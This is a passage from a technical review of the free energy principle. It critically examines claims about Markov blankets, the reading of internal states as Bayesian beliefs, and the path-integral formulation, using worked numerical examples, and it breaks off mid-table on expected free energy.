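For the houses, this sum is −1/6. Heins and Da Costa agree with the critics that, in general, a missing influence does not imply a blanket. They add that in nonlinear systems, the circulation linking two states should depend only on those two states. Otherwise extra terms appear, and even a one-way influence may not produce the expected independence.

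They dispute the claim that Markov blankets are rare, because "rare" presupposes a distribution over possible systems. If interactions are local, as they are between neighbouring molecules, each row of Q and each column of H may consist mostly of zeros. In a large system, the non-zero entries of a given row and column will then rarely line up, so the sum usually vanishes. The counting argument doesn't apply here because it assumes a smooth distribution, and a distribution that favours exact zeros is not smooth.

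The number of connections per state must stay small as the system grows. If a row and a column each have 5 non-zero entries in random positions among 1,000, the chance that none coincide is about 98 per cent. With 50 non-zero entries each, it is about 7 per cent.

A bigger difficulty is that local influences do not guarantee the zeros in Q and H that the argument needs. In the loop with one missing link, each state influences only the next, but the Hessian still has a non-zero entry between inside and outside. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that the assumption depends on prior beliefs about real systems, and say that future work should check it in realistic models.

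### Tests away from equilibrium

Heins then joined two of the critics in a test on nonlinear systems. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) measured the conditional mutual information between inside and outside given the blanket. This is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the product of their separate distributions, all conditional on the blanket. It is zero only if the blanket is exact.

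One of the systems Aguilera and colleagues tested was a pair of coupled Lorenz systems. A Lorenz system is a set of three equations, originally a simplified model of convection, that behaves chaotically. Friston and colleagues had found Markov blankets in a bell-curve approximation of such a pair, which they used because the direct decomposition of the Lorenz equations did not yield a proper probability density. Aguilera and colleagues instead simulated ten million trajectories of the coupled equations themselves. They found clear dependence between inside and outside given the blanket, and almost none when they removed the coupling as a control. They acknowledge that the earlier paper claimed blankets only for the approximation. Still, the result means that a blanket in the approximation may be absent from the system it approximates.

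Their other system was a kinetic Ising model, a network of six binary units that influence one another at random strengths, which is small enough for exact calculation. When the influences were symmetric, the network reached equilibrium and the blanket was exact, because the network's energy then splits into one part for the inside and the blanket and another for the outside and the blanket, so the probabilities factorise. When the influences were asymmetric, the dependence between inside and outside given the blanket grew with the distance from equilibrium, across 10,000 random networks for each setting. This dependence was especially large near the point where the network switches between ordered and disordered behaviour.

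This is awkward for a theory that emphasises nonequilibrium steady states. Not every departure from equilibrium destroys a blanket, though, since the one-way loop keeps an exact one while it circulates. Both test systems had only six variables, and the authors acknowledge that larger systems might behave differently.

### Approximate blankets in large systems

The claim that large systems are more likely to have Markov blankets is called the "sparse coupling conjecture". Sakthivadivel (2022) sets out to prove a weaker version in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*. He calls the sum in Heins and Da Costa's criterion the blanket index. A blanket is exact if the index is zero for every pair of internal and external states, and weak if the index is small compared with its largest possible value.

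He gives a physical reason for the softer notion. A cell constantly exchanges molecules with its surroundings, so requiring total separation would be wrong. The cell's existence depends on a few slowly changing quantities, and the fast exchanges average out over the time those quantities take to change. The blanket therefore has to screen only those quantities, on that timescale.

In the proof, he treats the products Q_ηi H_iμ as independent, bounded random numbers with mean zero, so positive and negative products tend to cancel. In a system with n states, the probability that the index for one pair exceeds a fraction ε of its maximum is less than 2e^(−(n−1)ε²/2). For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.014. To bound the probability that any pair exceeds that fraction, he multiplies by the number of pairs. With 400 internal and 400 external states, the result is greater than 1 and therefore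 uninformative. For n = 10,000, with the same proportions of internal and external states, it is below 10⁻¹⁴.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the products average to zero. In the example of the houses, the product is negative whatever the strength of the weather's effect. Suppose ten independent features of the weather, such as sunshine and wind, each act on both houses with strength 1. The ten products are all −0.042, so they add up instead of cancelling. The partial correlation of the houses given all ten features is 10/14 = 0.71, compared with 0.2 for a single feature. With a hundred features it is 0.96. If each feature instead warmed or cooled each house at random, the products would have mixed signs, and a hundred features would typically leave a partial correlation of only about 0.1. Large systems therefore gain a blanket when the shared influences are unrelated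 to one another, and lose it when the inside and the outside respond to them in the same way.

The definition of a weak blanket has a related problem. Sakthivadivel divides the index by the number of possible terms, but a small average doesn't imply near-independence. For the houses, the average shrinks in magnitude from −0.083 with one feature to −0.038 with ten, so the blanket seems to improve even though the dependence more than triples.

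Sakthivadivel says that his assumptions describe a particular class of complex systems, not physical systems in general. *On Bayesian Mechanics*, a review he co-wrote with Ramstead and others, states the result more broadly. The 2022 preprint says that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets, and that the critics had shown only that blankets are rare in small, low-dimensional systems. The journal version says more cautiously that the conjecture holds "in an approximate form" for systems with quadratic surprisal, but it still claims that blankets are ubiquitous. The theorem does not support that claim, because nobody has shown that most physical systems satisfy its assumptions.

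### Blankets as a matter of degree

Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, treats the blanket as a graded property of space instead of looking for exact blankets. At each point, a "Markov blanket density" between 0 and 1 measures how nearly independent the inside and outside are, given the local blanket. Agents tend to move towards regions of lower density, where they are more strongly coupled to their surroundings. On this view, the free energy principle holds in some places and fails in others.

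Treating independence as a matter of degree makes sense given the examples above, where exact independence is fragile and near-independence is common. Aguilera and colleagues already used a graded measure, conditional mutual information. For two states with a bell-curve distribution, it is −½ ln(1 − r²), where r is the partial correlation. That gives 0.02 for the two houses with one shared feature of the weather and 0.36 with ten.

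Possati also argues that inference is possible only where the density is below 1, because full independence given the blanket would leave no coupling between inside and outside. This confuses independence given the blanket with outright independence. In the three rooms, the end rooms are independent given the middle one, so the density would be 1, but their temperatures still have a correlation of 0.33. The expected temperature of each end room, given the middle room's temperature, is half that temperature, so the middle room also carries information about both.

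## How internal states are read as beliefs about external states

The most distinctive claim of the free energy principle is that if a thing has a Markov blanket in its steady-state density, an observer can read its internal states as a belief about the external states, and their motion as the updating of that belief. Friston and his collaborators have argued for this in several ways since 2013. These arguments differ in which states label the belief and in which surprisal the free energy F bounds, so an objection that defeats one may not affect another.

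### The argument step by step

The steady-state version has five steps.

1. Each blanket state b fixes a most likely internal state, written μ̂(b), and a distribution over external states, p(η | b).
2. An observer can pair the two, so that μ̂(b) becomes a label for p(η | b). The labelled distribution is the variational density q. The function that takes μ̂(b) to the most likely external state η̂(b) is the synchronisation map, σ.
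3. Internal and external states are independent given the blanket, so p(η | b) is also the posterior given all the particular states. The divergence of q from the posterior is then zero, and F equals the surprisal of the particular states.
4. If no solenoidal flow couples the autonomous states to the others, the flow of the autonomous states depends only on the slope of that surprisal. Replacing the surprisal with F gives f_α = (Q_αα − Γ_α)∇_αF(π), a descent on F plus circulation.
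5. Statisticians perform variational inference by adjusting a belief to lower F. An observer can therefore describe the internal states as inferring the external ones, and the active states as helping to lower F by changing what the thing senses.

Only the claim that q is the exact posterior needs the blanket. Aguilera and colleagues point out that a synchronisation map can exist without one, and the two houses that share the weather are an example. Given the weather b, the most likely temperature of each house is 0.5b, so the map from one to the other exists and is the identity. But the two temperatures are still correlated given the weather, so p(η | b) is not the exact posterior p(η | b, μ).

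### When a synchronisation map exists

The pairing in the second step fails if two blanket states share a most likely internal state but have different distributions over external states. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, worked out the condition for systems with a Gaussian steady state. There, the internal mean μ̂(b) and the external mean η̂(b) are linear functions of b, and the spread of p(η | b) is the same for every b. A map from μ̂ to η̂ exists exactly when every change in the blanket that leaves μ̂ unchanged also leaves η̂ unchanged.

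Suppose a cell has one receptor for sugar and one for acid, and its internal chemistry responds only to the sum of the two signals. "Much sugar, little acid" and "little sugar, much acid" then lead to the same internal state. If the water outside differs between the two cases, no function of the internal state can describe the water correctly in both.

With one state in each group, a map exists if the internal state depends on the blanket, or if neither the internal nor the external state does. Da Costa and colleagues tested this in simulations. They drew a million samples from a Gaussian distribution with a blanket, sorted them into bins by blanket state, averaged the internal and external states in each bin, and applied the map to the internal averages. The result matched the external averages when the condition held, but not when it failed. In the row of three rooms, the condition would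 fail if the internal room were perfectly insulated. Its expected temperature would be zero whatever the temperature of the middle room, while that of the external room would still be 0.5b.

The condition holds with probability 1 if the couplings are drawn at random and the internal states have at least as many dimensions as the blanket. This is why Friston and colleagues restrict the simple form of the principle to particles with few sensory states.

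Like an exact blanket, a synchronisation map does not rule out direct influence between internal and external states. Da Costa and colleagues give a system with an exact blanket in which the internal and external states act on each other directly, with strengths of 2 and −2. The blanket's influences on them are weaker, 0.5 on the internal state and −1.5 on the external one. The synchronisation map exists, so the system counts as inferring its surroundings, although most of this influence is direct rather than through the blanket. Only the particular partition excludes such systems.

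### A belief in numbers

In the three rooms, the external room's temperature, given the middle room's temperature b, is normally distributed with mean 0.5b and variance 1, written N(0.5b, 1). The most likely internal temperature, μ̂, is also 0.5b, so the synchronisation map leaves μ̂ unchanged and the variational density is N(μ̂, 1). If the middle room is at 2, μ̂ is 1, and the belief is that the external room is at about 1, with a standard deviation of 1.

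The internal room's temperature is seldom exactly at its mode. Da Costa and colleagues extend the definition to every internal state by giving each one a belief with mean σ(μ) and the same variance as the posterior. Here that belief is N(μ, 1), and its divergence from the posterior is ½(μ − 0.5b)². The divergence is zero at the mode, but the internal temperature fluctuates around the mode with a variance of 1, so the divergence averages 0.5 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

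That is a large error for this system. An observer who ignored the rooms and always held the prior belief N(0, 1.5) would have an average divergence of only 0.30. Squared errors give the same ranking. Estimating the external temperature by the internal one gives a mean squared error of 2, while always guessing zero gives 1.5. The internal temperature does carry information about the external one, because dividing it by three gives an estimate with a mean squared error of 1.33. But the internal room's own fluctuations count as evidence about the outside when its temperature is read through the synchronisation map.

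In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr accept that internal states can be read as performing inference only on average. They compare this with averaging a brain's responses to many presentations of the same stimulus. Averaging the internal room's state over a hundred occasions with the same b would reduce the divergence from 0.5 to 0.005 nats. An experimenter can do this, but an animal has to act on its current internal state. A better defence is that a large system can average over many internal states at once. If a hundred internal states each followed 0.5b with independent fluctuations of variance 1, σ would depend on their average, and the divergence would again be 0.005 nats.

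Biehl and colleagues also object that the label μ̂(b) depends only on the blanket state, so it is unclear in what sense the internal states encode the belief. If the blanket is exact, the internal states also can't predict the external states better than the blanket does. Predicting them equally well would still be an achievement for a system that has to compress many sensory signals into a few internal states. But then the interesting question is how much information about the external states is lost in the compression, which defining q through μ̂ doesn't address.

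### The lemma of 2013

Friston's 2013 paper made a stronger claim, which he called the free energy lemma. According to the lemma, the active and internal states of any ergodic system with the required partition descend a free energy built from a belief q(η | μ), a density labelled by the actual internal state μ. Friston argued that the flow also descends the surprisal of the particular states, so the slopes of the divergence between q and the posterior must vanish. He concluded that the divergence is at its minimum, so q equals the posterior.

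Biehl and colleagues note that this argument derives consequences from the existence of a suitable q without showing that one exists. Their counterexample has one state in each group. Every state relaxes towards zero at rate 1, and the only influence between groups is from the active state to the external state, with strength 0.5. This is like a pump that changes the water outside a cell without affecting the cell's interior. The system has both the particular partition and an exact blanket.

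The expected external state is 0.25a, so the posterior changes whenever the pump's state a changes. The belief q(η | μ) can't change with it, because μ is independent of a. The divergence between the two therefore depends on a. This adds a term to the slope of F that is missing from the pump's actual flow, so the lemma fails here for every choice of q(η | μ).

Their next example shows that q need not equal the posterior when the slopes of the divergence are zero. The four states form a chain in which neighbours influence each other with strength 0.5, and the posterior is N(0.5s, 1). Let q be N(m, 1), with the same m for every internal state. The divergence is ½(m − 0.5s)², which contains neither a nor μ, so its slopes with respect to both are zero and the equations of the lemma hold. But with m = 10 and s = 0 the divergence is 50 nats, so q is far from the posterior.

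Friston, Da Costa and Parr reply in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* that the size of the divergence does not matter. If F exceeds the surprisal by the same amount everywhere, the two have the same slopes and give the same dynamics. They add that the belief should be labelled μ̂(b), not μ, and admit that the 2013 paper left this out.

The point about slopes is correct, but it counts against the inferential reading. If a wildly wrong belief and an exact one fit the same motion equally well, we cannot tell from the motion what the system believes. Something else has to determine q, and in the later papers it is fixed by definition.

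### When the divergence is zero by definition

Biehl and colleagues had noted that the lemma becomes trivially true if q may depend on the blanket states, since one can then set q equal to the posterior. The later versions nearly do this. Friston and colleagues write that one can "stipulatively define" the conditional density over external states as labelled by the internal mode. F then equals the surprisal of the particular states, so a descent on one is a descent on the other. Friston himself raised the charge of sleight of hand in his 2019 monograph.

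The argument also depends on a change made in the physics papers, which replace the surprisal of sensations with the surprisal of all the particular states, including the internal ones. If q is exact and F bounds only the surprisal of the blanket states, F does not depend on μ, so the internal states have no gradient to descend. Including the internal states adds the term −ln p(μ | b) to F. The internal flow descends this term, which measures how unusual the internal state is for that blanket state.

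The three-room example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the middle room is at 2 and the internal room is at 3, two degrees above its most likely value. The internal room's actual flow is then −3 + 0.5 × 2 = −2. With b held at 2, the table lists how far F is above its minimum over μ and the flow predicted by descending F at the rate Γ = 1.

| Definition of F | F above minimum | Part due to divergence | Predicted flow |
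|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of b, with belief N(μ, 1) | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Surprisal of b and μ, with exact belief | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Surprisal of b and μ, with belief N(μ, 1) | 4 | 2 | −4 |

The first row is variational inference as statisticians practise it, where b is the data and only the divergence changes. It predicts the flow correctly without setting the divergence to zero. The second row is the later physics version, which also predicts the flow correctly but leaves no error to correct. The third is the free energy of Da Costa and colleagues, which has its minimum in the right place but predicts a flow twice as fast as the real one. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* allows for such a mismatch, since its equation for approximate inference holds only when the divergence varies slowly with the particular states, and here the divergence varies exactly as fast as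 the surprisal.

With a single internal state, any flow towards the mode descends every function whose only minimum is at the mode, and the speeds agree because the two end rooms are alike. The success of the first row therefore does not establish that the internal room performs inference.

The agreement no longer holds if a fourth room is added at the end of the row with the same coupling. The third and fourth rooms are now both internal, and σ gives the belief about the external room a mean of 0.6 times the temperature of the third plus 0.3 times that of the fourth. Suppose the middle room (now the second of four) is at 0, the third is at −0.5 and the fourth is at 2. The mean is then 0.3 when it should be 0. Heat from the fourth room warms the third, and the mean rises at 0.225 per unit of time. The internal states are moving towards their most likely values and their surprisal is falling,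 but the belief is getting worse.

The internal flow reliably lowers the surprisal of the particular states, on average and apart from circulation, but it lowers the error of the belief only in favourable cases. Da Costa and colleagues simulated linear systems after an improbable blanket state and found that the average free energy fell almost steadily as the systems relaxed. They attribute this to the low free energy of regions with high steady-state density. That explanation applies to anything that returns to its usual states, including the bead in its trap, and does not depend on the quality of any belief. In another of their simulations, solenoidal flow first drove the internal state into regions where its predictions were inaccurate, and the predictions improved as the system settled.

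### Whether this is variational inference

In the physics version q is exact, so F can fall only if the surprisal falls, whereas in statistics F can fall only through the divergence. If the internal room stays at its mode while the middle room drifts from 2 back to 0, F falls by 1, of which complexity accounts for 0.33 and inaccuracy for 0.67. The belief is exact throughout, so the fall in F comes entirely from the change in evidence.

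Friston and colleagues answer the objection that the Bayesian interpretation is superficial by arguing that the most probable path of the autonomous states is also the path a Bayesian filter would follow. This argument applies to whole paths and assumes very small fluctuations within the particle, so it can support the path version of the principle but does not fix the steady-state argument.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr defend the change of description as useful. One can regard their mercury thermometer as a physical system responding to heat or as a device that infers the temperature of its surroundings. They argue in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* that someone who wanted to build one would start from a generative model and minimise its free energy, rather than start from the equations of motion and their steady state. This is a fair case for F as a design tool.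 The engineer chooses q and the model in advance, the divergence is generally not zero, and the device may turn out to infer badly. With a thermometer that already exists, however, the observer reads q off the steady state, so q can't be wrong.

Da Costa and colleagues show that, given the sensory states, the expected active states minimise F, as the expected internal states do. They interpret this as control, like that of a thermostat. The target is the centre of the steady-state density, and the density's inverse covariance determines the strength of the correction. If the integral and rate of change of the sensory signal are also represented, the result resembles proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, the most common control method in engineering. Engineers, however, choose a target and then test whether the controller reaches it, whereas here the target is wherever the system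 already tends to be, so the expected active state necessarily reaches it.

### The average of the flow and the flow of the average

Aguilera and colleagues object to the claim that the most likely internal states descend F. At steady state, the free energy gradient gives the average flow of the internal states over all occasions when the blanket is in state b. The claim, however, concerns how the most likely internal state μ̂(b) changes as b changes. It therefore depends on treating these two quantities as the same, as several papers do.

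The quantities differ even in the simplest examples. Suppose b is at 2, both in the three rooms and in the two houses.

| | Three rooms | Two houses |
|---|---|---|
| Average flow of the internal state | 0 | 1 |
| Average rate of change of its most likely value | −0.5 | −1 |

On a warm day the houses are on average still warming, because they lag behind the weather. But the weather tends to return to normal, and the most likely house temperature, 0.5b, falls with it. The average flow and the rate of change of the most likely temperature also disagree in the three rooms, which have an exact blanket, unlike the houses. When the middle room is at 2 and the internal room is at 1, the internal room's average flow is zero. But the middle room is cooling, so the most likely internal temperature is falling.

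Aguilera and colleagues show that, for weakly coupled linear systems, the average flow matches the motion of the most likely external state to first order only if there are no fluctuations and the thing observes its surroundings without affecting them. In their simulations with six variables, a quantity that followed the average flow soon diverged from the actual most likely external state. It wandered like a random walk because it accumulated errors from fluctuations that the average flow leaves out. This happened even when the fluctuations were very small and the thing only observed.

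Some later papers make the weaker claim that the flow follows the free energy gradient only on average. Aguilera and colleagues answer that such an average may mislead. They describe a system that spirals in towards a resting point even though its average flow for a given blanket state points away from that point. Averaging for a fixed blanket state leaves out the history that led to each moment, and that history affects what the system does next.

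Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, concede that the average of the flow is generally not the flow of the average. They trace the confusion to the notation in a 2020 paper by Thomas Parr, Da Costa and Friston, which put the dot for "rate of change" over the symbol for the expected external state, when the equation should have used the average rate of change. They deny that the principle ever needed the two to be equal, and add that it leaves open whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described that way.

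The corrected equation is right if it refers to the external state itself. In the three-room example, when b is 2, the external room's average rate of change is zero, and so is the slope of the surprisal at the room's most likely temperature (the mode). But Ramstead and Sakthivadivel also state the claim in words, as "the flow of the mode is on average the drift component". The external room's mode is 0.5b, and it falls at 0.5 per unit of time, so this wording repeats the error that the new notation removes.

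A similar problem affects the more recent account by Friston and colleagues. They divide the motion of the autonomous states into a fast flow towards the most likely state and a slow flow of the most likely state itself, and express both in terms of F. The fast part is correct. In the three rooms, the internal room does move towards 0.5b. But F by definition has no slope at the most likely autonomous state for a given sensory state, so a descent on F would leave that state where it is, even though it moves whenever the sensory state does.

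The equation does hold for a different path, the one the autonomous states take without fluctuations of their own when the whole history of the sensory states is given. This path lags behind the most likely state. If the middle room warms steadily by 1 per unit of time, the most likely internal temperature rises by 0.5 per unit of time, and an internal room without fluctuations ends up 0.5 below it. The divergence is then 0.125 nats. If the internal room responded ten times faster, the lag would be 0.05 and the divergence about 0.001. The belief is never quite exact, but its error depends on how fast the thing responds and how fast its surroundings change, both of which an experimenter can measure.

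## The path of least action

The steady-state version of the free energy principle assigns a probability to each state a system can be in at one moment. The path version assigns a probability density to each trajectory the system could follow over a period of time, and treats the most probable trajectory as the system's characteristic behaviour. The path version does not need a steady state. It also replaces the flow of the most likely state, which caused problems in the steady-state argument, with the path a thing would take without fluctuations.

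### The action of a trajectory

Take the Langevin equation in one dimension, ẋ = f(x) + ω, and let time pass in short steps of length dt. In each step the flow moves the state by f dt, and the fluctuations add a normally distributed kick with variance 2Γdt. The surprisal of moving by Δx in one step is therefore

−ln p(Δx | x) = (Δx − f dt)²/(4Γ dt) + ½ ln(4πΓ dt)

The numerator is the square of the kick that the step requires. The last term is the same for every step, so it drops out when we compare paths. Kicks in different steps are independent, so their surprisals add up, and as the steps shrink the sum becomes an integral:

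A = ∫ (ẋ − f)²/(4Γ) dt

Lars Onsager and Stefan Machlup published an action of this kind in 1953. The quantity under the integral, called the Lagrangian, is never negative, and it is zero along the whole path only if ẋ = f(x) throughout. So the path of least action from a given starting point is the one the flow alone produces.

Suppose f(x) = −x and the state starts at 1. Without noise, the state decays to 0.37 after one unit of time, and this path has zero action. A path that stays at 1 for the same time needs a steady push of 1 against the flow, so its action is 1/(4Γ).

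| Γ | Action of staying at 1 | Density relative to the decaying path | Standard deviation of the position after one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.21 |

The last column shows how far real trajectories scatter around the path of least action, which none of them follows exactly. Here this path is also the average path, because the flow is linear and the noise is Gaussian. The two can differ when the flow is nonlinear.

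Friston and colleagues point out that the entropy of paths is easier to calculate than the entropy of states, because the fluctuations are the only source of uncertainty once we know the starting point. Reducing Γ tenfold lowers the path entropy by 1.15 per step, whatever the flow.

### Where the divergence term comes from

Friston and colleagues' Lagrangian has one more term, half the divergence of the flow. In one dimension this is ½f′(x), where f′ is the slope of the flow. The derivation above evaluated the flow at the start of each step, but they use Stratonovich path integrals, which evaluate it at the midpoint, where the flow differs by about ½f′Δx. This changes the squared kick by an amount proportional to f′(Δx)². Because the kicks make (Δx)² about 2Γdt on average, the change adds ½f′dt to the action at each step.

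Where f′ is negative, the term reflects neighbouring trajectories drawing together, which makes the system more likely to stay close to a path through that region. With f(x) = −x, the slope is −1 everywhere, so every path of the same duration gets the same correction and the comparison in the table still holds.

When the flow is nonlinear, a path that departs from it can be more probable than the noise-free path. Let f(x) = −x³, with Γ = 0.5 and a start at 1. After one unit of time the noise-free path has fallen to 0.58. Its action is −0.82, which comes entirely from the divergence term. A path that stays at 1 needs noise to cancel the flow, which adds 0.5 to its action. The slope of f at 1 is −3, so the divergence term contributes −1.5 and the total is −1. Staying at 1 is therefore about 1.2 times as probable as following the flow. With Γ = 0.05, cancelling the flow adds 5 instead of 0.5,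 and the noise-free path is about 75 times as probable as staying.

Friston and colleagues drop the divergence term for simplicity. They note that this is safe over times short enough for the flow to be nearly linear, or when the fluctuations are vanishingly small. Under the same conditions, the most probable path is the flow without noise.

### Comparison with Hamilton's principle

Hamilton's principle has the same variational form. The Lagrangian is integrated along a path, and the path taken is one for which small changes leave the total unchanged to first order. This Lagrangian is kinetic energy minus potential energy, so the action has units of joule-seconds, whereas surprisal has no units. In Hamilton's principle, both the starting and end points are fixed, and the result is an equation for acceleration. In the free energy principle, only the starting point is fixed, and the result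 is an equation for velocity.

The resemblance to classical mechanics is closer if we also fix the end point. With f(x) = −x, suppose the state starts at 1 and must be back there after one unit of time. The least-action path then satisfies ẍ = x, which is Newton's law for a ball rolled up a hill whose top is at 0. The state decreases to 0.89 halfway through and then returns to 1. With Γ = 0.5, the action is 0.46, slightly less than the 0.5 for staying at 1.

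The action above contains the flow f, so minimising it can only return the flow that the modeller put in. This therefore doesn't explain why the equations of motion hold, although Ramstead and colleagues treat the principle of stationary action as the reason they do. If the path version adds anything, it must come from rewriting the action as a free energy.

### Independent histories without a steady state

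Under the particular partition, the action of a whole system is a sum of four terms, one for each group of states:

A = ∫ [(η̇ − f_η)²/(4Γ_η) + (ṡ − f_s)²/(4Γ_s) + (ȧ − f_a)²/(4Γ_a) + (μ̇ − f_μ)²/(4Γ_μ)] dt

No term contains both η and μ, even with the divergence terms included, so internal and external histories are independent given the starting state and the blanket's history. This is the earlier step-by-step proof with the product of probabilities written as a sum of surprisals.

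The argument does not require a steady state. In the example of the two unheated houses, if the outdoor temperature wanders with no tendency to return to normal, so that ḃ = ω_b, its spread grows forever and no steady state exists. The temperature histories of the two houses are still independent given the history of the outdoor temperature.

The starting state still matters. When the weather has a steady state, the temperatures of the two houses have a partial correlation of 0.2 given the present weather. An observer who records the weather from noon onwards, without knowing how warm either house was at noon, starts with that correlation. After one unit of time it has fallen to 0.03, because the effect of each house's earlier temperature fades. Friston and colleagues take the independence of the starting states from the steady-state blanket, which brings back the assumption that the path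 version was meant to avoid. An observer can do without that assumption by measuring the starting state or, if its effect fades, by waiting.

### A path as a single point

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* gives the fullest statement of the path version. It uses generalised coordinates of motion, which treat position, velocity, acceleration and the higher derivatives as separate states. Their values at one moment determine the path around that moment through its Taylor series. For example, the decaying path e^(−t) has the values (1, −1, 1, −1, …) at t = 0. The series gives 0.3750 for the state at t = 1 with derivatives up to the fourth order, and 0.3681 with derivatives up to the sixth. The true value is 0.3679. Friston and colleagues report that six orders are enough for most simulations.

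The method requires smooth fluctuations because a path driven by white noise has no well-defined velocity. Friston and colleagues argue that this requirement suits biology, where the fluctuations are usually the output of other dynamical systems and so are smooth up to some order.

In these coordinates a whole path is one point, written x⃗, and the path of least action minimises the surprisal of that point, L(x⃗). A simulation can find it by following

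dx⃗/dt = Dx⃗ − ∇L(x⃗)

The operator D replaces each entry in the list with the next one, so the position changes at a rate given by the velocity, the velocity at a rate given by the acceleration, and so on. The gradient term corrects a list whose entries do not fit the flow, such as a velocity of 2 at a point where the flow is −1. On the path of least action the gradient is zero, and the equation reduces to dx⃗/dt = Dx⃗, which is true of any smooth path. The gradient term therefore moves a simulation towards the path, but adds no information about a system already on it.

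### The free energy lemma for paths

The argument in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* runs parallel to the steady-state one. For every path of the blanket there is an internal path of least action, and there is a posterior distribution over external paths. Friston and his co-authors conjecture that different blanket paths always lead to different internal paths. An observer can then use the internal path as a label for the posterior, which defines the variational density:

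q_μ(η⃗) = p(η⃗ | s⃗, a⃗)

The lemma states that the internal path of least action minimises the free energy of these beliefs about external paths. The proof applies the steady-state argument to paths. Because q is exact by definition, F equals the surprisal of the particle's path and has the same minimum. The lemma's content therefore depends on whether internal paths can label these beliefs.

The path of an internal state can carry more information than its value at a single moment. Suppose an internal state μ follows μ̇ = −μ + s, where s is the signal from a receptor. Since s = μ̇ + μ at every moment, the path of this single state determines the whole history of the signal, however long and varied.

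The general conjecture is doubtful. Its justification is that the space of continuous paths has infinitely many dimensions, and that maps between two such spaces are typically one-to-one. But in the earlier example of a cell with a sugar receptor and an acid receptor, the interior responds only to the sum of the two signals. Raising one signal and lowering the other by the same amount therefore leaves the internal path unchanged, however many dimensions the space of paths has. The same problem arises for responses other than sums, because the internal state's rate of change is a continuous function of the signals at that moment, and a continuous function of two signals takes the same value for many different pairs. A one-to-one map therefore requires at least as many internal states as there are blanket states that vary freely. To label the posterior, it is enough that blanket paths with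 the same internal path also have the same posterior.

The lemma also covers things that nobody would describe as inferring anything. For example, a tape that records a microphone's signal is magnetised differently for every signal, so its magnetisation labels the exact posterior over whatever caused the sound, although somebody would still have to work out that posterior from the tape.

### Internal states as a Bayesian filter

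The comparison with Bayesian filters gives a stronger link to inference. A Bayesian filter predicts how a hidden quantity will change, then corrects the prediction with each new observation. Friston and colleagues show that if a particle has no active states, and its internal states stand for the expected external states and their derivatives, its internal path follows the same equation as a generalised Bayesian filter. This filter extends the Kalman–Bucy filter, which engineers use for linear systems.

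In this form the free energy consists mainly of squared prediction errors, which measure how far the estimated external motion and the sensory motion each depart from the flow in the model. Each squared error is divided by four times the corresponding Γ, so errors have less weight where the fluctuations are large. A modeller needs only the flows and the sizes of the fluctuations, and does not have to solve the Fokker–Planck equation for a steady-state density.

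Whether a particle is a filter depends on details the lemma does not specify. Suppose an external quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and relaxes at a rate of 1. It reaches the particle's interior as a signal y with added white noise of covariance 0.25. Let the internal state follow μ̇ = −kμ + y, where k is the rate at which the influence of past input decays.

| Estimate of the external quantity | Mean squared error |
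|---|---|
| No signal, always guessing the average | 1 |
| Internal state with k = 1, scaled as well as possible | 0.6 |
| Internal state with k = 3, multiplied by 2 | 0.5 |
| Kalman–Bucy filter | 0.5 |

With k = 3 the internal state is the Kalman–Bucy filter, apart from a factor of 2. With k = 1 it gives too much weight to old signals. Both satisfy the lemma, because the whole history of the signal can be recovered from either internal path. An observer who recorded the path with k = 1 could recover y and run the optimal filter, but then the observer would be doing the inference. The equivalence therefore gives the word "inference" a testable meaning, because an experimenter could measure k and the noise to find out how close a particular cell comes to the optimal filter.

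### Active states and conservative particles

The lemma covers only internal paths. It extends to active paths only if they are independent of external paths given the sensory path, which the particular partition does not guarantee. Suppose a random muscle twitch moves the eye and shifts the image on the retina to the left. A moving object could have caused the same shift. If we know the history of the image and learn that nothing outside moved, we can conclude that the eye did. Given the sensory path, the external path therefore carries information about the active path, because both affect the image.

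Without fluctuations in the particle, the eye's movement follows exactly from the starting state and the sensory path, so learning about the outside doesn't help predict it. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* defines a conservative particle as one that has active states and whose sensory, active and internal states all follow paths of least action. Friston and colleagues call it a precise particle. Its internal and active paths both minimise free energy. Action lowers F by making the predicted sensations come true, which improves accuracy.

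Friston and colleagues argue that large things such as people are precise because random fluctuations average out, as they do in the summed activity of thousands of neurons. Averaging works well when the fluctuations are independent, but less well for a particle whose flow is chaotic, and they also associate precise particles with chaotic flow. If small differences double every unit of time, a fluctuation one ten-billionth the size of the system grows as large as the system after about 33 units.

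Without sensory fluctuations, there is also less to infer. If a sensory state follows ṡ = η − s exactly, then η = ṡ + s, so the sensory path determines the external state. Uncertainty remains only when several external paths would produce the same sensory path.

### Expected free energy

For conservative particles, the surprisal of an autonomous path α (a path of the active and internal states) takes a form that resembles a theory of decision-making. The derivation starts from an identity, in which the average runs over the external and sensory paths that could accompany α:

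−ln p(α) = E[−ln p(η, s, α) + ln p(η, s | α)]

Expanding both joint probabilities gives a term for the uncertainty about α once η and s are known, and another for the uncertainty about s once η and α are known. Without fluctuations both sit at the same lower limit, so they cancel. What remains is

−ln p(α) = E[−ln p(s)] − E[KL[p(η | s, α) || p(η | α)]]

The average surprisal of the sensations is the expected cost. The KL divergence measures how much the sensations would change beliefs about the outside, and its average is the expected information gain. The right-hand side is the expected free energy. For these particles it equals the action of the path, so it is not a bound on a surprisal, as variational free energy is. The most probable path therefore looks like a choice that trades off preferred sensations against informative ones.

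Suppose food is equally likely to be on an animal's left or right. The animal can stay in the dark or switch on a light to see where the food is. The table compares an animal that senses darkness, food on the left and food on the right equally often with one that spends most of its time in the dark.

| | Equal sensations: dark | Equal sensations: light | Mostly dark: dark | Mostly dark: light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
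| Expected cost | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.22 | 2.30 |
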